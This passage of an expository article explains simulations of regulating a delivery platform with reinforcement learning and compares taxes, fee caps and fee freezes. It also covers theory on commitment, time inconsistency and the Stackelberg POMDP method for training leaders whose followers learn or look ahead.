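A lockdown pushes the market towards that extreme. Suppose the platform offers a buyer meals worth 0.8, and the buyer knows a restaurant whose meals are worth 0.7. At a friction of 0.1, a direct order is worth 0.6, so the platform adds 0.2 per query, or 2 over a month of ten queries. At a friction of 0.9, a direct order is worth nothing, so the platform adds 8 over the month. The trained platform raises its fees during the shock, as expected.

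Welfare during the shock is much higher with the platform than without it, because people can still trade. But sellers fail about as often in both cases:

| Share of sellers that fail | No platform | Unregulated platform | Platform that also values its users' surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sellers | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.29 |
| Core sellers | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.28 |
| Niche sellers | 0.88 | 0.45 | 0.17 |
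| Cheap sellers | 0.52 | 0.81 | 0.43 |

Core sellers are close to the centre of the market and have at least two buyers nearby. Niche sellers are far from the centre and have at most one buyer nearby. Cheap sellers have prices in the lowest quarter, wherever they are, so they can also be core or niche.

The platform changes which sellers fail. Without it, a niche seller gets too few nearby queries to survive a lockdown. The platform helps by bringing it buyers from further away. But it hurts low-priced sellers, because they earn less on each sale and a flat subscription fee takes a larger share of their income.

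Their closure also hurts the buyers who relied on them. A buyer at price level 0.2 has a budget of 2 for ten queries, which pays for only four meals at 0.5 each. Welfare therefore stays lower than it was before the shock, and buyers and sellers together end up with less than they would have had without the platform.

The last column of the table shows a platform that maximises its revenue plus 0.4 times the surplus its users get from it. Wang and colleagues compare real rules with this ideal, since a regulator cannot order a company to care about its users. Maximising this sum roughly halves the number of failures.

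### Taxes and caps on a single fee

Each of the four taxes took 20 percent of one kind of platform income: buyer subscriptions, seller subscriptions, referral fees, or everything sellers pay. Under each tax, the market behaved about the same as it did without regulation. Sellers still went bankrupt, and welfare still fell after the shock. Tax rates of 40 and 60 percent changed the size of the fees but not this pattern.

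A tax on one kind of income gives the platform a reason to collect the same money in another way. At a referral rate of 0.1, a seller with a price of 0.5 and 16 platform sales in a month pays 0.80 in referral fees, of which the platform keeps 0.64 after a 20 percent tax on those fees. If the platform drops the referral rate to zero and raises the seller's untaxed subscription fee by 0.80, the seller pays the same and the platform keeps the full 0.80.

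The switch can make a seller worse off. A seller with a price of 0.2, a cost share of 0.3 and the same 16 sales earns 2.24 before it pays the platform. With a subscription fee of 1.50 and a referral rate of 0.1, it pays 1.82 and makes a profit of 0.42. After the switch, it pays 2.30 and loses 0.06.

The trained platform responded similarly. When Wang and colleagues taxed referral income, the platform lowered the referral rate and raised its subscription fees during and after the shock. Sellers ended up with more surplus than without the tax, and buyers with less. When they taxed seller subscriptions, the platform raised the referral rate sharply, and sellers ended up with less surplus. A regulator who wanted to help sellers would therefore have to know which fee the platform would raise in response to a tax.

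A cap on the referral rate alone has much the same effect. Wang and colleagues set the cap at 10 percent, the level Jersey City chose in 2020. The platform raised its subscription fees, and more buyers and sellers stayed off the platform, especially before the shock, when they could still trade directly. Buyers and sellers got less surplus from the platform.

### Capping every fee

The results changed when the caps covered all three fees, at 2 for each subscription and 10 percent for referrals. The platform charged the maximum for every fee except the buyer fee before the shock. More sellers survived, and welfare after the shock was about the same as before it.

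When every fee is at its limit, the platform can increase its revenue only by keeping more members or arranging more sales. That brings its interests closer to those of its sellers, who need to stay open.

Fee caps are hard to set. A cap that is too high would change nothing. The simulation is less informative about caps that are too low, because the simulated platform has no costs of its own. It earns something at any positive fee, so it never shuts down or stops serving an area. A real delivery company has to pay couriers and support staff, so it could do either if the cap were too low.

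Wang and colleagues acknowledge that setting good caps takes detailed knowledge of the market. They therefore looked for a rule that needs less.

### Freezing the fees and freeing the matches

They propose holding the platform to the fees it would choose without a shock and letting it match buyers with sellers as it likes. The regulator can read the fees off the platform's price list and does not have to inspect its matching algorithm, which is usually secret.

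Wang and colleagues used Bayesian optimisation to choose the frozen fees, which were 1.2 for buyers, 2.0 for sellers and a referral rate of 10 percent. They then compared a platform that learned its matching policy with one that used the best-match rule.

| | Best-match rule | Learned matching |
|---|---|---|
| Welfare | 973.1 | 989.4 |
| Platform revenue | 241.6 | 261.3 |
| Left for buyers and sellers | 731.5 | 728.2 |
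| All sellers that fail | 0.44 | 0.34 |
| Core sellers that fail | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Niche sellers that fail | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| Cheap sellers that fail | 0.86 | 0.78 |

The third row is not in the paper. It is welfare minus the platform's revenue.

Before and during the shock, the platform mostly used the seller-aware rule, which sends orders to sellers who have gained little from the platform that month. The frozen fees make this in the platform's interest. Since the simulation never replaces a seller who closes, a closure with eight months left in the year can cost the platform 16 in subscriptions, as much as it earns in referral fees on 320 meals priced at 0.5. In a city where new restaurants soon replace closed ones, the platform would have less reason to protect existing sellers.

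During a lockdown, the platform can provide this protection without losing many orders, because buyers who would normally refuse a weaker match and order directly will accept it.

As the shock faded, the platform raised the quality threshold and sometimes used the profit-driven rule, which favours expensive sellers because they pay more in referral fees. Wang and colleagues attribute the change to buyers regaining their alternatives. The approaching end of the episode may also have contributed, because a seller saved in the eleventh month has almost no time left to pay subscriptions.

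### How much the freeze itself achieves

If training worked, learned matching was certain to earn at least as much revenue as the best-match rule, because the platform can learn that rule. Interestingly, welfare also rose and seller failures fell.

Welfare rose by 16.3, less than 2 percent, and the platform's revenue rose by 19.7. Buyers and sellers as a group therefore got slightly less than under the best-match rule, but the 3.3 difference is too small to distinguish from chance. On these numbers, the platform keeps the whole gain from smarter matching. Sellers who would otherwise have closed are better off, while others get worse matches or fewer orders as a result.

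Cheap sellers gain little. Wang and colleagues call the fall in their failure rate from 0.86 to 0.78 substantial, but the rate is 0.81 on an unregulated platform and 0.52 in a market without a platform. Matching cannot help them much because the freeze keeps the seller fee at its normal level, even if that level was already hard for them to cover. If ten sellers shared 100 queries equally, a seller with a cost share of 0.3 would need a price of at least one third to cover a fee of 2, and most of the cheap sellers in this market charge less than that.

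It is also hard to say how much of the improvement comes from the freeze, because the frozen fees are nearly the same as the caps that had already worked. The seller fee and the referral rate are identical, at 2 and 10 percent, and only the buyer fee differs, at 1.2 against a cap of 2. The experiment therefore gives more evidence for low fees on both sides of the market than for setting them at the platform's own past levels.

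The baseline is also unclear. Wang and colleagues say that the best-match platform had the same frozen fees, but they cite the results of the run with capped fees. Ma's dissertation repeats the numbers and the description without citing that run. If the description is right, lower fees cut the failure rate from 0.57 to 0.44, and better matching cut it further to 0.34.

Nobody trained a platform that was free to set both its fees and its matches, which Wang and colleagues list as an extension. In the market solved by hand, an unregulated platform with that freedom kept both sellers open because doing so raised its revenue. If the larger market worked the same way, some of the benefit now attributed to the fee freeze would be due to the matching.

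### When the platform sees the freeze coming

The platform in the experiment sets its fees without information about the later freeze. A real platform might expect one, particularly if regulators had frozen fees in an earlier crisis, and it would then have a reason to raise its fees in advance.

A small example gives an idea of the size of this effect. Suppose a platform with ten potential sellers charges a monthly fee $f$. In a normal month $10(1-f/4)$ sellers subscribe, and in a crisis month $10(1-f/8)$ do, because they have fewer alternatives. The best fee in a normal month is 2, which earns 10. Now suppose that with probability $q$ a six-month crisis starts next month, and the regulator freezes the fee at this month's level. The platform chooses $f$ to maximise

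$$10f\Big(1-\frac f4\Big)+6q\cdot10f\Big(1-\frac f8\Big),\qquad\text{so}\qquad f=\frac{10+60q}{5+15q}.$$

If the freeze is certain, the platform charges 3.50. It gives up 5.6 of this month's 10 in revenue and gains 28.1 over the next six months. Even with a 10 percent chance of a freeze, it charges 2.46, almost a quarter more than it would with no risk of one. Sellers would pay that higher fee in every normal month, whether or not a crisis followed.

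A regulator could reduce this incentive by freezing fees at their level on a date well before anyone expected the crisis, or at their average over several years. Neither would remove it entirely, because a patient platform would take even a distant reference date into account. The folded problem could represent this if the state recorded the fee that a freeze would impose and whether a freeze is in force, and if the transition function included the chance that one begins. Wang and colleagues' market includes none of these.

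### What theory adds about caps

*Platform Equilibrium* (Eden, Ma and Parkes, 2023) proves bounds that hold for a whole class of markets, whereas simulations give results for particular ones. In this class, each buyer wants one item and each seller has one to sell. A seller who stays off the platform can sell only to buyers it already knows, while a seller who joins can sell to anyone but pays the platform a fraction $\alpha$ of the price. Prices settle at the highest level that clears the market.

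Without a cap, the platform may prefer a small market to a large one. Suppose ten buyers know no sellers, and ten sellers offer identical items. The first buyer values an item at slightly more than 10, the second at 10/2, the third at 10/3, and so on down to 1. If $k$ sellers join, they all sell at the value of the $k$-th buyer, so total sales are slightly more than 10 if one seller joins and exactly 10 if more do. Since nobody can trade without the platform, it can take the whole price, and it earns most when only one seller joins. Welfare is then about 10, compared with 29.3 if all ten sellers joined.

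With identical items, this kind of loss grows only slowly with the size of the market. Eden and colleagues prove that welfare is at least a constant times $1/\log N$ of the best possible, where $N$ is the smaller of the number of buyers and the number of sellers. When items differ, welfare can fall to about $1/N$ of the best possible.

A cap on the fee gives a guarantee that does not depend on the size of the market. If the platform may charge at most $\alpha$, then

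$$\text{welfare}\;\ge\;\frac{1-\alpha}{2-\alpha}\times\text{the best possible welfare}.$$

The proof uses the decisions of sellers who stay off the platform. If a seller could get a price $p^{\text{on}}$ on the platform and gets $p^{\text{off}}$ outside it, staying off means that $(1-\alpha)\,p^{\text{on}}\le p^{\text{off}}$. The seller therefore already gets at least a fraction $1-\alpha$ of the price it could get on the platform. Adding this up over all sellers limits the loss to a factor of $1/(1-\alpha)$. The full bound is $1+1/(1-\alpha)=(2-\alpha)/(1-\alpha)$, where the added 1 accounts for buyers who move to a better seller and leave the old one without a customer.

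A market with three buyers and three sellers shows that no better guarantee is possible. Each buyer knows one seller and values that seller's item at 1. Each buyer would also value one other seller's item at just under 2.43, and this seller is different for each buyer. With a fee of 30 percent, a seller who joined alone would get a price of just under 1.43 and keep just under 1, so it is an equilibrium for all three to stay out. Welfare is then 3, or 41 percent of the possible 7.29. All three joining is also an equilibrium, but the guarantee has to hold in the worst equilibrium.

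| Fee cap | Guaranteed share of the best welfare | Guaranteed share for buyers and sellers alone |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| 15% | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| 0% | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Tightening the cap from 30 to 10 percent barely improves the guarantee for total welfare. It helps buyers and sellers more, because they keep a larger part of what the market produces. Even a fee of zero guarantees only half of the optimal welfare, because sellers can still get stuck in an equilibrium where too few of them join.

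These are worst cases, so they do not show that a tighter cap improves any particular market. In the market solved by hand, one cap on the seller fee lowered welfare from 60 to 38. That market also differs from the theorem's, because Eden and colleagues' platform has only one fee, so a cap on it covers everything the platform can charge. They leave buyer and seller subscriptions to future work. Their result therefore fits the simulation in which Wang and colleagues capped all the fees, but does not apply to a referral cap that leaves the other fees free.

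A second gap in the simulation is that menu prices never change. *How Do Digital Advertising Auctions Impact Product Prices?* (Bergemann, Bonatti and Wu, 2024) models sellers who set their own prices and sell both on and off a platform. Buyers on the platform can see a seller's outside price, so the seller cannot charge them more than that. Raising the outside price lets the seller charge more on the platform.

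Bergemann and colleagues find that capping the dollar amount of a percentage commission on each sale leads sellers to post higher prices, which can harm consumers. With a 20 percent commission capped at $3, a seller charging less than $15 keeps 80 cents of each dollar it adds to its price. Above $15, it keeps the whole dollar, so it has more reason to raise the price.

This cap limits the dollars taken per sale, while the laws described earlier limit the percentage. The sellers in this analysis also have no production costs, which removes a common reason for prices to fall when commissions do. A restaurant that spends $7 on a meal has to charge $10 to break even at a commission of 30 percent, and $8.24 at 15 percent. The result still gives reason for caution in reading the simulated caps as a forecast, because a real cap would also change what restaurants charge.

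### The regulator as a leader above the platform

So far the regulator has had a short list of rules to compare. It could instead search for the best rule, which would make it the leader and the platform its follower. If $g$ is a rule, $R$ the platform's revenue and $W$ the welfare of the market, the regulator's problem is

$$\max_g\;W(g,\pi_g),\qquad\text{where }\;\pi_g\;\text{ maximises }\;R(\pi;g).$$

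There are then three levels: the regulator, the platform, and the buyers and sellers. Folding the buyers and sellers into the platform's environment removes the lowest level, since they follow the same rule whatever the regulator does. Folding in the platform is harder because its policy $\pi_g$ solves a planning problem that changes with $g$, so the platform must be retrained for each rule the regulator considers.

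Ten possible levels for each of three caps make 1,000 rules. Testing each rule with two training runs of 30,000 episodes, as in the experiments above, would take 60 million simulated years. The regulator could shorten this by trying a few rules and moving towards the better ones, but it might miss a better rule if the platform's response changes abruptly. In the hand-solved market, welfare is 60 under a loose cap, 38 under a tighter one and 68 under a still tighter one. A regulator that started with the loose cap and tightened it gradually would see welfare drop and turn back before reaching the cap that gives 68.

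Imperfect training can also make a rule look better than it is. If a platform trains badly under one rule, it may settle on lower fees than a well-trained platform would charge, and sellers do well as a result. A regulator who picks the best of 1,000 results is likely to pick some rules like this, but a real platform would soon find the higher fees. The 2 percent welfare gap between the two kinds of matching suggests how small the differences between rules can be. Before trusting a winning rule, the regulator would have to train several platforms from scratch under it.

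One could also train a single platform on many rules by drawing a rule at random for each episode and giving it to the network as an input. The regulator could then test a new rule without further training, but the platform may respond a little less well to each rule than one trained for that rule alone.

Wang and colleagues cite the AI Economist, an early system with learning at two levels that Zheng, Trott and colleagues published in 2022. The leader is a planner that learns to set income taxes in a simulated economy, and the taxpayers learn how to respond. Three of the system's five creators, Stephan Zheng, Alexander Trott and David Parkes, also worked on the platform simulation, where the regulator's rules are fixed in advance. The Stackelberg POMDP is a more general method for leaders whose followers learn, and a regulator could in principle use it with the platform as the follower.

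Whatever the method, the platform's trained response is of little use unless the regulator's commitment is believable, because the calculation of $\pi_g$ assumes that the rule will stay in place for the whole year. New Jersey's rules changed within weeks of Jersey City's first order. A platform that expects a cap to lapse may accept losses to keep its restaurants until then, or fight the cap to try to end it sooner.

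## When followers look ahead or learn

Buyers and sellers in Wang and colleagues' simulation consider only the coming month. A restaurant that must spend money before joining a platform cannot decide that way, because whether it recovers the money depends on fees the platform has not yet set.

Suppose a seller pays 6 to set up on a platform and then earns 4 in each of two years, before fees. There is no discounting, and fees cannot be negative. The seller earns 8 in total, so the platform and the seller have 2 to divide after the set-up cost.

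If the platform sets each fee when the year begins, it will charge 4 in year two, because by then the seller has already spent the set-up cost of 6 and will accept any fee up to that year's earnings. The seller foresees this and stays out, since its first-year earnings of 4 cannot cover the set-up cost even if the first fee is zero. The platform then earns 0. If the platform could make a binding commitment to fees totaling 2 over the two years, the seller would break even. Assuming the seller joins when it breaks even, the platform would earn 2.

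The platform loses the seller because it can set its year-two fee freely, so a regulator can help the platform by limiting that fee. With a cap of 1.50 on each year's fee, the platform charges 0.50 and then 1.50, the seller joins, and revenue rises from 0 to 2. The seller also joins under a fee freeze, with a fee of 1 in each year. The earlier check on training assumed that a cap never raises the best possible revenue, so it fails when followers look ahead and the platform cannot commit.

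The platform could also pay the seller a joining bonus of 2 and take 4 in year two, which again leaves it with 2. The rest of this section assumes it cannot.

### Why the usual folding fails

To include this seller in the transition function, we need the probability that it joins, given the state and this year's fee. With a first-year fee of 1, the seller joins if the platform's policy is to charge 1 again in year two, and stays out if the policy is to charge 4. The state and the action are the same in both cases, so no single probability is correct for both.

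A platform that ignored this might estimate the probability from its records. If it has charged 1 each year and sellers have joined, it concludes that a first-year fee of 1 brings sellers in. It also knows that sellers who have set up will pay up to 4. The best plan in this folded problem is therefore to charge 1 in the first year and 4 in the second, for a predicted revenue of 5. But sellers who learn of the plan stay out, and the platform earns 0.

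Kydland and Prescott (1977) described this problem for governments in *Rules Rather than Discretion*. Economists were then proposing to plan policy with control theory, the mathematics of steering a system over time, which includes MDPs. Kydland and Prescott objected that control theory suits systems that respond only to present and past policy, whereas people also respond to the policy they expect.

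Their two-period argument fits the seller. Let $f_1$ and $f_2$ be the planner's choices, $x_1=X_1(f_1,f_2)$ and $x_2=X_2(x_1,f_1,f_2)$ the public's decisions, and $S$ the planner's objective. A planner who chooses $f_2$ only when period two arrives takes $x_1$ as given and picks the point where

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_2}\frac{\partial X_2}{\partial f_2}+\frac{\partial S}{\partial f_2}=0.$$

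A planner who commits in advance has one more term to count:

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_2}\frac{\partial X_2}{\partial f_2}+\frac{\partial S}{\partial f_2}+\frac{\partial X_1}{\partial f_2}\left[\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_1}+\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_2}\frac{\partial X_2}{\partial x_1}\right]=0.$$

The added term is the effect of the second choice on the public's first decision, multiplied by what that decision is worth to the planner. For the platform, the second choice is the year-two fee, and the first decision is whether the seller sets up. Once year two arrives, the fee can no longer affect that decision, so the planner wants to change the plan. Economists call this *time inconsistency*.

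The problem can arise even when the planner isn't greedy. In one of Kydland and Prescott's examples, a government would prefer that nobody build houses on a flood plain, but it would build dams to protect any houses built there. People know this, so they build, and the government then pays for the dams. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, in *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004), uses a tax on capital, which is closer to the seller's case. Savers decide how much to invest one period before the tax applies. If the government sets the rate only after they have invested, a high rate can no longer discourage them, so the government is tempted to set one. Savers who expect this invest less.

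Kydland and Prescott also considered a planner who keeps re-estimating people's behaviour and re-optimising. In most of their examples, this process settled on the consistent plan, which is worse than the best one. In some, it never settled and made the economy less stable. The platform with the faulty records would settle on the consistent plan. After its plan of 1 and 4 fails, its new records show that sellers no longer join at a fee of 1, and its model gives it no reason to promise anything about year two.

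Dynamic programming has the same defect when followers look ahead, because the best action in the last period of this market is a fee of 4. Gerstgrasser and colleagues point out that equilibria found this way rule out promises the leader would later want to break, so the leader's payoff can be lower than under a Stackelberg commitment.

### Threats the leader never carries out

When the follower is far-sighted, the leader may also need a policy that depends on more than the current state. Vorobeychik and Singh (2012), in *Computing Stackelberg Equilibria in Discounted Stochastic Games (Corrected Version)*, study games that extend an MDP to a leader and a follower who both look ahead. They had first published a theorem that the leader never needs such a policy, but Conitzer found a counterexample, which the corrected paper presents.

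The counterexample can be described as a two-month game between a platform and a restaurant. In month one, the restaurant can put leaflets with its phone number into its delivery bags. If it does, it gains 1 and the platform loses 100. In month two, the platform can hide the restaurant from its app, in which case the restaurant loses 100 and the platform loses nothing. The market moves from month one to month two whatever either of them does, so the state in month two consists only of the month.

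A policy that depends only on the state treats the restaurant the same in month two whether or not it distributed leaflets, so the restaurant always gains by distributing them and the platform loses 100. If the platform instead commits to hiding the restaurant only if it distributed leaflets, the restaurant does not distribute them and the platform loses nothing. Since the 100 could be any number, the best state-based policy can be arbitrarily worse than one that also depends on past actions. When followers used fixed rules, the state had to contain everything that affected the market. Here the platform must also remember the leaflets, even though they have no later effect on the market.

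Vorobeychik and Singh prove that state-based policies are enough when the leader and the follower have identical payoffs and discount factors, which is far from true of a platform and its sellers.

The best commitment can be hard to compute even when the leader knows the whole game. Letchford, MacDermed and colleagues (2012), in *Computing Optimal Strategies to Commit to in Stochastic Games*, prove that finding it is NP-hard whether the leader remembers nothing, a fixed number of past steps or everything. Their proof for unlimited memory builds games in which choosing threats amounts to solving the knapsack problem, which asks for the most valuable set of items under a weight limit.

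A small case shows how. A follower can accept a certain loss of 5 and end the game, or enter one of three equally likely situations. In each situation it can pay the leader or refuse, and after a refusal the leader can impose a loss as large as the payment would have been:

| Situation | Follower's loss if it pays, or if the leader punishes it | Leader's gain if the follower pays |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 9 |
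| 2 | 9 | 12 |
| 3 | 12 | 15 |

The follower pays only where the leader has committed to punishing a refusal. If the leader makes all three threats, the follower expects to lose 9 by entering, so it stays out and loses 5, and the leader gets nothing. If the leader makes threats only in situations 1 and 2, the follower's expected loss from entering is exactly 5. The follower enters, and the leader expects 7, the most it can get. With many situations, finding the best set of threats means solving a large knapsack problem.

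Letchford and colleagues also let the leader send signals that recommend actions to the follower, and they give an approximate method for games with signals and unlimited memory. *Efficiently Solving Turn-Taking Stochastic Games with Extensive-Form Correlation* (2024) continues this work with fast algorithms for games in which players take turns.

### Why short-sighted followers are easier

This trouble does not arise when followers consider only the present period, so Zhong and colleagues can plan backwards. Their followers' behaviour in the last period depends only on the leader's policy in that period, so the leader can solve that period first. This fixes the value of reaching each state, which the leader adds to its payoffs in the period before. Each step is a one-period Stackelberg game, and the leader's later choices do not change followers' earlier responses.

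Zhong and colleagues' leader knows everyone's rewards but has to learn how the market moves from state to state. They bound its *regret*, its total loss over $K$ episodes compared with the best policy. With $H$ periods per episode and $d$ features describing the market, regret grows no faster than $H^2\sqrt{d^3K}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. Quadrupling the number of episodes therefore doubles the bound on total regret and halves the bound on average loss per episode. *Stationary Strong Stackelberg Equilibrium in Discounted Stochastic Games* similarly identifies short-sighted followers as a case in which standard planning algorithms find the Stackelberg equilibrium in state-based policies.

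The assumption can still give the wrong forecast. A short-sighted seller would never pay 6 to earn 4 in the first year, so a platform using this model would predict that no fee could attract the seller and would overlook the promise that earns the platform 2.

### Putting the announced fees into the state

One fix is to have the platform announce its fees in advance and to include the announcement in the state. Kydland and Prescott's equations suggest this, since they make people's current decisions depend on the state, the current policy and the rule for future policy. In the two-year market, the platform's first action is the pair $(f_1,f_2)$. The seller joins if the sum is at most 2, and afterwards the platform can only charge what it announced. The transition function is now well defined, and the best announcement earns the platform 2.

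Even if the platform announces only a fixed fee schedule for one year, there are far too many possible schedules to search, and a fixed schedule cannot react to a shock. If it instead announces what it will do after every possible history, it must choose its entire policy at the start, and planning month by month no longer saves any work.

A notice period is a more practical version. Suppose the platform has to set its fees two months ahead, and sellers look no further ahead than that. The state contains this month's and next month's fees, which is six numbers for the three kinds of fee, and the action sets the fees for the month after. Together, the state and action contain every fee the sellers consider. If some sellers look three months ahead, folding the sellers into the environment is only approximate again. A platform could also announce a formula, such as a base fee plus a supplement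 that depends on off-platform friction. It would then have only a few numbers to choose, but it could not use any policy the formula cannot express.

### The Stackelberg POMDP

Gerstgrasser and colleagues keep the full policy and instead let the followers examine it. Their October 2026 paper calls the result the *Stackelberg POMDP*. It needs a *response procedure*, an algorithm that takes a leader's policy and returns the behaviour the followers settle on. The procedure can access the policy only through queries. Each query gives the leader a history it might have observed, and the leader returns an action drawn from its policy for that history.

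One training episode has two phases:

1. In the *response phase*, the procedure sends its queries one at a time and updates the followers' behaviour after each answer. The leader receives no reward.
2. In the *reward phase*, the market starts afresh and runs once. The followers keep the behaviour the procedure returned, and the leader collects its reward.

The two-year seller needs to query the platform's policy twice, for the fee at the start of year one and for the fee at the start of year two if the seller has joined. If the platform answers 1 and then 4, the seller calculates that it would lose 3, so it stays out in the reward phase and the platform earns 0. If the platform answers 1 both times, the seller joins and the platform earns 2. A high fee in year two now lowers the platform's reward within a single episode.

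Followers can also learn by trial and error. Gerstgrasser and colleagues describe a follower that plays a full game against the leader with each of $K$ candidate behaviours and keeps the one that earned the most. With five candidates and a twelve-month game, this takes up to 60 queries. The buyers and sellers of the previous sections follow a fixed rule and need no queries, so the response phase is empty and the ordinary folded problem remains.

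### The theorem

Gerstgrasser and colleagues restrict the leader to *memoryless* policies in the Stackelberg POMDP, so its action may depend only on the current observation. Each observation is a complete history of what the leader has seen in the market. Despite the name, a memoryless platform can therefore use everything it knows about its buyers and sellers, but not the list of queries it has already answered.

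By the theorem, every leader policy in the original game corresponds to a memoryless policy in the Stackelberg POMDP with the same expected reward, and vice versa. A best memoryless policy is therefore a best commitment against the given response procedure.

To see why, write $\mathcal{B}(\varphi\mid\pi)$ for the probability that the procedure returns follower behaviour $\varphi$ when the leader's policy is $\pi$, and $V(\pi,\varphi)$ for the leader's expected reward when these two meet. The leader's objective in the original game is

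$$J(\pi)=\sum_{\varphi}\mathcal{B}(\varphi\mid\pi)\,V(\pi,\varphi).$$

In the response phase, the leader answers every query by drawing from $\pi$, as the procedure requires. By induction, the procedure's internal state after each query has the same distribution as in a separate run on $\pi$, so the phase ends with behaviour $\varphi$ with probability $\mathcal{B}(\varphi\mid\pi)$. The reward phase then runs the market afresh with the followers' behaviour fixed at $\varphi$, so by the argument for fixed rules its expected reward is $V(\pi,\varphi)$. The response phase gives no reward, so the expected total reward over both phases is $J(\pi)$.

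The theorem covers followers who look ahead, learn or never reach an equilibrium, as long as the procedure uses only queries. It does not guarantee that training will find the best policy. The procedure also starts from scratch in every episode, whereas real restaurants start from wherever the platform's last policy left them. A modeller studying a change in policy therefore has to build that starting point into the procedure.

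### One policy in both phases

Restricting the leader to memoryless policies prevents it from cheating. If the two-year platform could tell the phases apart, it could answer the queries with 1 and 1 and then charge 1 and 4. The seller would join and lose 3, and the platform would earn 5. This is time inconsistency again, now inside the training episode, because the followers would have responded to a policy that the leader does not use.

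Gerstgrasser and colleagues tested this with a five-round Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, both players get −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the cooperator gets −3. Before play, the follower asks what the leader does in the first round, after the follower cooperates, and after the follower defects. Leaders that could not see whether they were answering questions or playing averaged −0.8 per round, which is what a leader gets by defecting in the first round and then cooperating as long as the follower does. Leaders that could see this averaged 0, the best possible payoff. They gave answers that led the follower to cooperate, then defected in every round.

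Even a small leak can make training fail. In *Oracles & Followers*, an earlier paper by Gerstgrasser and Parkes, this happened when the leader's observations included a step counter. A platform network like Wang and colleagues' LSTM could also learn to recognise which phase it was in if it carried its internal values from the queries into the reward phase. To avoid this, one can clear the memory and feed in the whole market history at every query.

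Rewarding the leader during the response phase would also change the problem. Gerstgrasser and colleagues used a game in which both players want to choose the same option, but the leader gets 2 if they match on A and 1 if they match on B, while the follower strongly prefers B. The follower has ten practice rounds to adapt. When only the final game counted, all 25 trained leaders held out for A and got 2. When the practice rounds counted too, only 5 of 25 held out, and none did when the leader lost 5 for a mismatch. The other leaders settled for 1, because holding out lowers the leader's total reward while the follower is still learning. A real platform may well be right to count this period, since it loses real money while restaurants adapt, but it is then no longer searching for the best long-run commitment.

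### Why the leader must learn from the queries

Skipping the response phase and letting the follower respond perfectly at once would shorten episodes, but Gerstgrasser and Parkes prove that learning can then fail. In one game, neither policy gradients nor Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action, finds the leader's best policy. This happens because a good threat, like the one about leaflets, deters the follower, so the leader never reaches the situation in which it would carry out the threat and gets no experience there. The response phase includes direct queries about that situation.

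It is also not enough to run the response phase and then train the leader on the reward phase alone. Gerstgrasser and colleagues show this with a game that has one query. The leader chooses $a$ and the follower chooses $b$, each 0 or 1, and the payoffs are

$$R_{\text{leader}}=2b-a,\qquad R_{\text{follower}}=1\text{ if }a=b,\text{ otherwise }0.$$

Here $a=1$ represents a discount that costs the platform 1, and $b=1$ represents a seller joining, which brings the platform 2. The seller wants to join only if there is a discount. The platform is the leader and offers the discount with probability $p$. The seller asks once whether there is a discount, gets an answer $X$ that is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, and plays $b=X$. In the reward phase the leader draws a new action $A$ with the same probabilities and earns $2X-A$. Its expected reward is $2p-p=p$, so the true gradient with respect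 to $p$ is $+1$ and the leader should always offer the discount.

A policy-gradient method does not know this formula. It multiplies the reward by a *score*, which shows how raising $p$ would change the log-probability of the action taken, and averages over many episodes. For a draw $Y$ the score is $(Y-p)/(p(1-p))$. At $p=\tfrac12$ this is $+2$ for a 1 and $-2$ for a 0, and the four possible episodes are equally likely:

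| Answer $X$ | Action in play $A$ | Reward | Reward × score of $A$ | Reward × score of $X$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | −1 | −2 | +2 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | −4 | +4 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | +2 | +2 |
| **Average** | | | **−1** | **+2** |

A method that updates only on the reward phase uses the fourth column and gets a gradient of −1. This gradient includes the discount's cost but not its benefit, because the seller's decision no longer depends on the leader's action by the time the leader acts. The benefit comes through the answer to the query, in the last column. Adding the two columns gives the correct gradient of +1. The same holds at any $p$ between 0 and 1.

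In a test with 25 random seeds, both methods started at $p=\tfrac12$ and made 1,000 updates of 64 episodes each. The leader ended up offering the discount 98.9 percent of the time with credit for the query and 1.1 percent of the time without it. More training would have made the leader without credit worse.

### Making the training practical

When Gerstgrasser and colleagues train the leader with PPO, the reward arrives only at the end of what can be a very long series of queries, and the same query may come from a follower that has barely started to learn or from one that has almost finished. The actor must not have information that distinguishes these cases, but the critic can, because it is not part of the final policy. The critic therefore receives the phase, the time and all or part of the followers' internal learning state. This makes its predictions more accurate without letting the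 leader exploit the extra information.

If the leader's policy is deterministic, the same query always gets the same answer, so the program can shorten the response phase by saving each answer and reusing it. During training, the actor still explores by drawing a random action the first time a history comes up, then reuses that action whenever the history recurs in that episode. Gerstgrasser and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to drawing a complete deterministic policy before the episode starts. In the one-query game, this removes the mismatch between answer and action that misled the learner. The action in play becomes $A=X$, the reward becomes $2X-X=X$, and the single draw has a gradient of +1. However, the leader can no longer commit to choosing actions with set probabilities, which helped it in Conitzer's two-by-two game.

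In one of their experiments, a leader trained this way sells one item to two buyers whose valuations it does not know. Each buyer sends one of two messages, and the leader then chooses whom to approach first and at what price. The buyers learn which message to send through a rule that gradually favours messages that would have given them a higher payoff. Each episode needs at most eight different queries. In the simplest market, all 25 trained leaders reached a welfare of 0.440, the highest any mechanism could achieve there, compared with 0.380 for the best sequence of offers without messages. With six possible valuations per buyer, training still beat the best scheme without messages, but no run reached the maximum.

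Training the followers in advance saves more training steps. One follower plays against many randomly chosen leader policies. Before each game, it receives the leader's answers to a few fixed queries as an extra input, and it learns to respond to them. The program then freezes this follower and trains the leader against it, so no follower has to learn from scratch during an episode. On a set of repeated two-player games, Gerstgrasser and Parkes' leader converged in about 50,000 steps, including the follower's training. Similar results were reported for an earlier method after 1.28 billion steps, but how early it reached them was not published.

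The same approach works when followers have to master a complicated task. Gerstgrasser and colleagues modified the arcade game Space Invaders so that a seller receives bullets and can sell them to a buyer, who gets more points for each hit. The average price was 0.656 when the seller committed first and 0.235 when the buyer did. The leader took most of the gains from trade in both cases.

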